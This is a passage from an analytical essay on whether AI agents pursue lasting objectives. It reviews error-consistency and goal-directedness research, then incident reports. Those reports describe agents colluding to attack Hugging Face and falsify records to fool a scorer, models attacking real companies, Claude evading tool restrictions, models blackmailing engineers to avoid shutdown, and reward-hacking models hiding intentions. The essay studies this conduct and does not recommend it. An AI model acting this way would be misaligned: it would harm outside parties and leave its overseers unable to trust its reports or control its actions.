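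Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. If advanced AI develops in the same way, its failures will look more like those of a system that pursues the right goal inconsistently than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

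*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small transformers had a large bias because they lacked the ability to imitate the program, not because they were aiming at something else. The risk argument is about systems that can do what we want but tend to do something else. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in small models often continue as models grow, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

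Even if the trend continues, the experiment doesn't test the situation that worries Hubinger and colleagues, in which an agent learns, for example, to seek red things instead of doors. The transformers had only one bowl, with one lowest point, so no second objective fitted the training data equally well. A better test would use two targets that coincide throughout training and then separate them.

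Sohl-Dickstein also argued that intelligence and the incoherence of errors rose together in two of the three settings where the team compared them. But those two were the 2023 survey and this experiment with bowls. Only the third measured the errors of actual language models, and its results were mixed.

### What a high score leaves open

A model that almost never fails can still have very high error-incoherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which scores 0.999 if we treat the second number as the squared bias. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer scores 0. The score describes the kind of errors a system makes, so it doesn't measure how capable the system is.

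Sohl-Dickstein accepted both examples but thought the nearly errorless model would be much safer than one with the same amount of error from bias. If it did pursue a goal that it wasn't trained to pursue, different copies wouldn't pursue the same one. This would be an important protection against copies working together, but it wouldn't prevent a single copy from doing a lot of damage. Suppose an agent steals a password in one run out of a hundred and then uses it with great persistence. If we score each run by whether the agent stole a password, the error-incoherence is 0.99, but within that one run the agent behaves exactly as the risk argument describes.

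One member of the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. The measure doesn't cover whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The version that Hägele and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference calls it "incoherence". They later adopted "error-incoherence" and softened some of their claims about superintelligence.

Another commenter thought the main finding was trivial, because everybody makes more mistakes on complicated tasks and mistakes count as variance. But consistent mistakes count as bias, and error-incoherence can fall as a task gets harder. If the erratic model's chance of failing each question rises from 10 to 60 per cent, its squared bias becomes 0.36 and its variance 0.24, so its error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The finding that longer attempts have more scattered errors therefore doesn't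 follow from the definition.

It is harder to infer goals from mistakes on a test. A student who believes something false about chemistry will answer the same question wrongly every time, but isn't pursuing a goal by doing so. Inconsistent behaviour doesn't show that a system lacks a goal either. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so if we measured errors against a single right move, we would classify perfect play as incoherent.

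A system that deliberately deceived people would also be hard to classify. Sohl-Dickstein says its failures would be mostly bias, because it would consistently bring about something we don't want. That is true if it acts on its goal during the test, but if it waits until nobody is testing it, the test will record only its ordinary mistakes, which could be as random as any other system's.

Scattered errors are still some evidence against the risk argument. Many of its proponents expect a system's abilities to extend to new situations more reliably than its good intentions do. One commenter pointed out that such a system should usually fail consistently, because it would be able to achieve its goal and would have no reason to vary its approach. A system that picked a new goal at random every day would keep undoing its own work. If errors remain scattered as models become more capable, it becomes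 somewhat less plausible that abilities extend more reliably than good intentions. The evidence is weak, because an agent could keep one goal for the length of a job and have a different one in the next run.

Hägele and colleagues note that bias can arise either because a model falls short of its training objective or because that objective differs from what the developers wanted. They believe their tests involved little of the second kind of bias, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer and the software tests closely match what the programmer wants. Where developers specify an objective badly, they worry that the second kind will come to dominate, because greater capability will remove the other errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of faking test results is a possible example. A better-trained model might cheat more reliably if training rewards cheating.

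The experiments therefore show that the 2025 models' failures on long tasks often varied, whereas we would expect a fixed wrong objective to cause the same failure repeatedly. They don't show that the models had no objective. The errors of an imperfect optimiser with the right objective would also vary, much as an archer who aims at the bullseye and misses leaves arrows scattered around it.

### Later models

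Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025, and companies have since released much more capable models. Later studies have used different measures of consistency, so none directly repeats the original tests.

Some studies found more consistent errors. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Llama 3.1 70B on 200 questions that required them to search for and combine facts. Each model attempted every question ten times. Claude followed nearly the same steps each time on 61 per cent of the questions where its most common answer was wrong, compared with 25 per cent for Llama.

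Mehta also tried taking the majority answer from three attempts. If Claude had been equally likely to fail on every question, this would have raised its accuracy from 81.5 to about 91 per cent. It rose only to 82.2 per cent, because Claude tended to fail the same questions each time. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps, which commit an agent to a wrong path. But some of the apparent consistency came from the marking, which rejected a few correct answers because of their wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

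A company that supplies data for AI reported a similar pattern in office work. De la Gueronniere (2026), in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, analysed more than 75,000 attempts by 18 models at tasks such as processing refunds and airline bookings. The analysis looked at tasks that a model sometimes passed but had failed at least twice. In about three quarters of these cases for GPT and Claude models, every failed attempt contained the same wrong entry.

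In one task, a guest had booked a property advertised with three bedrooms that had only two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund on all five attempts, but recorded it correctly as full three times and wrongly as partial twice. If we score only whether each attempt passed, the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance 0.24, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.6. The two failures were identical, even though this score makes them look fairly random. The model seems to have been unsure about one point in the refund policy, and repeating the mistake is not a reason to think it had the goal of recording refunds as partial.

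Models from different companies also tended to make the same mistakes. When two leading ones failed the same task, they shared at least one identical wrong entry 74 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unrelated tasks of the same kind. De la Gueronniere leaves open whether this comes from similar training or from ambiguous tasks. The company behind the study has a commercial interest in showing that models need better training and testing, so an independent replication would be valuable.

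Other results fit the hot mess theory better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks. Even the newest models often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. But the paper's consistency measure gives the same score to a model that always fails a task as to one that always passes it, so it describes all of a model's results, not only its errors.

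An agent can also be consistent in one respect and erratic in another. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied agents that repair software. Claude varied less than GPT-5 in the number of steps it took, but its finished repairs varied more, so which agent is more consistent depends on whether we compare steps or repairs.

All these tests repeat the same task. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can behave the same way each time it retries one task but have no common strategy across different tasks. The company with ten copies of its database agent could learn from the copies' mistakes whether the agent tends to delete backups. It would have to give the agent a different job to find out whether it deletes them to protect itself or to save disk space.

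## Do AI agents hold to an objective across situations?

An agent's objective can end with one job or carry over to the next. Suppose the database agent deletes backups only because the disk is full and it has to finish the job. Its objective is then task-bound, and we can infer little from it about how the agent will do its next job, answering customers' emails. But if the agent deletes the backups to hide mistakes that might get it replaced, it has a lasting objective, and we should expect it to hide mistakes in the emails too.

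We have reason to ascribe an objective to an agent if doing so predicts what it does in new settings, if it finds another route when we block one, and if it keeps pursuing the same result when we change the wording or context. An agent could meet all these conditions within a single task, so we have to change the task to show that its objective is lasting.

### Wanting and being able

An agent that does a job badly may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has towards a given goal, and score it like this:

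goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − result of acting at random)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall, so a random pair averages 16 cm. If the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.9 cm, it scores 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5. A model that measures less accurately and can average only 16.8 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are lower.

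To estimate what a model's abilities allow, the team tested it on each part of a task separately, then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed every part as well as it had in those tests. In the hardest tasks, the model had to build the blocks into two towers of similar height. The test program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Flint's test similarly disturbs a system to see whether it still reaches its target.

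In the spring of 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements, although more would have helped a great deal. With the noise the team used, measuring an 8 cm block and a 9 cm block once each ranks them correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and measuring each nine times does so more than 99 per cent of the time. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

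The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they reflect something about the model. But combining skills may itself be a skill. Someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may be unable to do both at once, and this measure would score them as if they weren't trying. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. It therefore also reads a model's beliefs about its surroundings from its activations, to check whether a bad move makes sense given those beliefs.

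Persistence can also make a model look more motivated than it is. Everitt and colleagues considered using the number of measurements a model takes as a sign of motivation, but noted that language models can get stuck repeating the same output. Their better test of persistence has a tower collapse partway through, and the model can either give up or rebuild it.

All these tests give the model a goal in the prompt, so they can show how fully it pursues what someone asks for, but not whether it has any other goals. A higher score isn't always better. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require an agent to limit how far it pursues a goal, as when someone tries to make money but won't commit fraud.

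### Asking models what they prefer

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for lasting objectives by asking models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios. It tests whether one utility function fits the choices, and finds that such a function fits better as models become more capable. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as the emergence of value systems that developers didn't program.

A good fit is unlikely to be luck. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if a model chose at random from each pair, its choices would fit a single ranking only about one time in ten million. But a model could give consistent answers because it has learned what people usually say. Most people would rather save a child than a car, and a model that predicts human opinion more accurately will contradict itself less often. *Utility Engineering* raises the question of whether models are merely parroting opinions, which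 consistency alone can't settle.

Forcing a model to choose between two options can also make its ranking look complete. A woman who can't rank her wedding album against a Fabergé egg would still name one if she had to. To find gaps in a model's ranking, we would have to let it answer "neither" and then see whether adding a dollar to one option changes its answer.

A real preference should also stay the same when we change how we ask. If a model chooses to save a museum over a library when we mention the museum first, but chooses the library when we reverse the order, we have only learned that it favours the first option. A model's answer can also depend on who it expects to read it. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 about its actions in a security incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm after being assured that no outside observer would see its answers.

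Even when a model answers consistently, its answers may not predict what it does. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but found reasons to take part in it during a business evaluation. What a model says it would choose is therefore weak evidence of the objective it will pursue when it has a job to finish and a way to cheat.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

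The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides much more evidence about what agents do, although nobody planned it as an experiment. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a security benchmark. Each had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible.

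OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include their written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

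Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they organised projects to replace the test programs with easier ones, falsify their own records and interfere with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find material there showing how the scorer worked.

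As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
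| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. It also found that the model doing the analysis often adopted the agents' point of view, so the counts may make their motives look neater or more innocent than they were.

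Even so, the transcripts are strong evidence that agents can keep pursuing a result despite many obstacles. When one approach failed, the agents tried others that required quite different skills, and they kept this up for days. A fixed routine for one kind of software error couldn't produce this behaviour.

### Were they pursuing the task, the score or something else?

The agents went beyond OpenAI's instructions, which were to use only the specified weakness, even though many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. An agent that cared about the task as OpenAI intended it would have reported that the task was impossible. At least one agent refused to join the attack. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

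Pursuit of a passing score explains more of what the agents did. They already had the flags and lacked only a way to get them accepted. In the cases METR saw, the agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. One agent that was about to finish had prepared a risky experiment on the scorer but called it off. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5 per cent chance of helping and might have more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining the agent's own result.

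Other agents did risk their own results for the group by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail but might teach the others how to cheat. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing and could raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.01 expected passes by volunteering and gain three for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse, because it would place no value on the group's gain.

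METR found several agents that described their help as altruistic. Recruiters pressured reluctant agents, including one with a very large budget left, so some of this apparent altruism may have been obedience. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could have made them treat another agent's request as an instruction.

Imitation may explain much of the attack's spread. When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined. Many took on a role without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. Agents also copied smaller things. One set up a mailbox for messages, and about seven minutes later another looked at it and decided to do the same. But agents that wanted the same information about the scorer might have joined the attack without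 imitating anyone, so we can't tell from the numbers alone how much of the spread was copying.

The first agents had nobody to copy, so imitation can't explain how the attack started. Most participants did get the goal of hacking Hugging Face from another AI agent, as Levine says. But METR's evidence suggests that they already had the goal of passing their tests, and that the attack was a way to achieve it.

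The behaviour of the agents in METR's sample makes a lasting objective harder to establish. Two thirds of them sought infrastructure or passwords, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to expect. But they did so mostly to influence their scores, and some agreed to experiments that they expected to end their own runs, which one coordinator called "permadeath". An agent whose overriding aim was to keep itself running would have refused.

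The agents were also all working on the same benchmark and expected the same kind of scorer, which gave them the same reason to want the same thing. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they shared an objective before the task. But a common obstacle and a way to exchange messages were enough to get hundreds of them to work together. This weakens the hope, based on the scattered errors of earlier models, that copies pursuing unwanted goals would fail to cooperate.

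Some of the behaviour recurred outside the incident. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. But agents could use a message board to pursue many different objectives. METR's investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. We would need to observe the agents doing other work to learn whether they seek high scores in every situation or only when someone is grading them.

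### Changing the evidence in front of an agent

Anthropic could test motives more directly after its Claude models attacked real companies during security exercises. Its September 2026 assessment covers four such incidents, which involved seven runs. The models had to find a flag and had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

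Anthropic first said the attacks happened because the models thought the internet they had reached was part of a simulation. To test this for three of the incidents, it restarted the models from partway through their original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they had seen.

Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Stronger signs that a system was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it did not attack only because it thought nothing was real. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without having done the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

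Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it usually carried on in Anthropic's reruns.

These experiments show how much factors other than the flag affected each model's behaviour. Authorisation affected what Opus 4.7 did, while the risk of harming real people had too little effect on Mythos 5. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Pursuit of the assigned task therefore explains these results better than it explains the Hugging Face attack. However, we can't tell whether the models were pursuing the task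 or a score, because finding the flag would achieve both.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. So models can differ greatly in what they will do to complete the same task. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real network.

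In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). We can't infer that it had a different objective in the other 34. An agent that finds the flag by permitted means has no need to break the rules, so a fair comparison would include only runs in which permitted means had failed.

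Milder versions of the same behaviour appeared in a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
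- It used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier security incidents.

No single objective obviously connects a form, a paid-for dataset and a blocked web page. A simpler explanation is that Claude was trying to finish whatever it was doing and had learned to treat some restrictions as obstacles. This tendency appears across situations even if no objective does. It could still make an agent dangerous in many different jobs, because the agent would be willing to break rules to get whatever result each new task called for.

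### Goals that aren't in the task

To find a lasting objective, we need cases where a model acts against its instructions to pursue something else. The best-known examples come from tests that use fictional scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

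Resistance to shutdown looks like the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro predicted, but an agent might also resist because shutdown would stop it from finishing its job. We could separate the two motives by telling the agent that a replacement would finish the job equally well. An agent that cared only about the job would then have no reason to resist.

Anthropic has suggested another explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as tracing the behaviour to internet text in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself, and reports its claim that newer models no longer behave this way. On this explanation, the model was imitating the AI characters in that text. We would expect it to resort to blackmail in situations that resemble those stories, whereas a lasting desire to survive should also affect its behaviour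 in routine tasks with no mention of an affair or an evil machine.

In later simulations, Anthropic found models that acted against the user's instructions, with motives such as protecting another model, influencing an evaluation or steering a human colleague. These cases are harder to explain as a model pursuing its assigned task too zealously. But the motives and the invented settings differ from case to case, so they don't yet show that a model keeps the same objective from one task to another.

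An Anthropic experiment published in November 2025 suggests how training could produce a broader tendency. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model trained on real programming tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The research paper's title attributes the change to reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. This supports the worry that a habit of cheating could spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. But reward may not have been the objective behind everything the model did, since helping a malicious user needn't raise its score. The model may instead have learned to behave like an untrustworthy assistant in general.

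Tests could also miss a lasting objective because the model hides it. A model with a bad goal might behave well in training to keep that goal from being corrected, and its developers could then infer very little from that behaviour about what it would do later.
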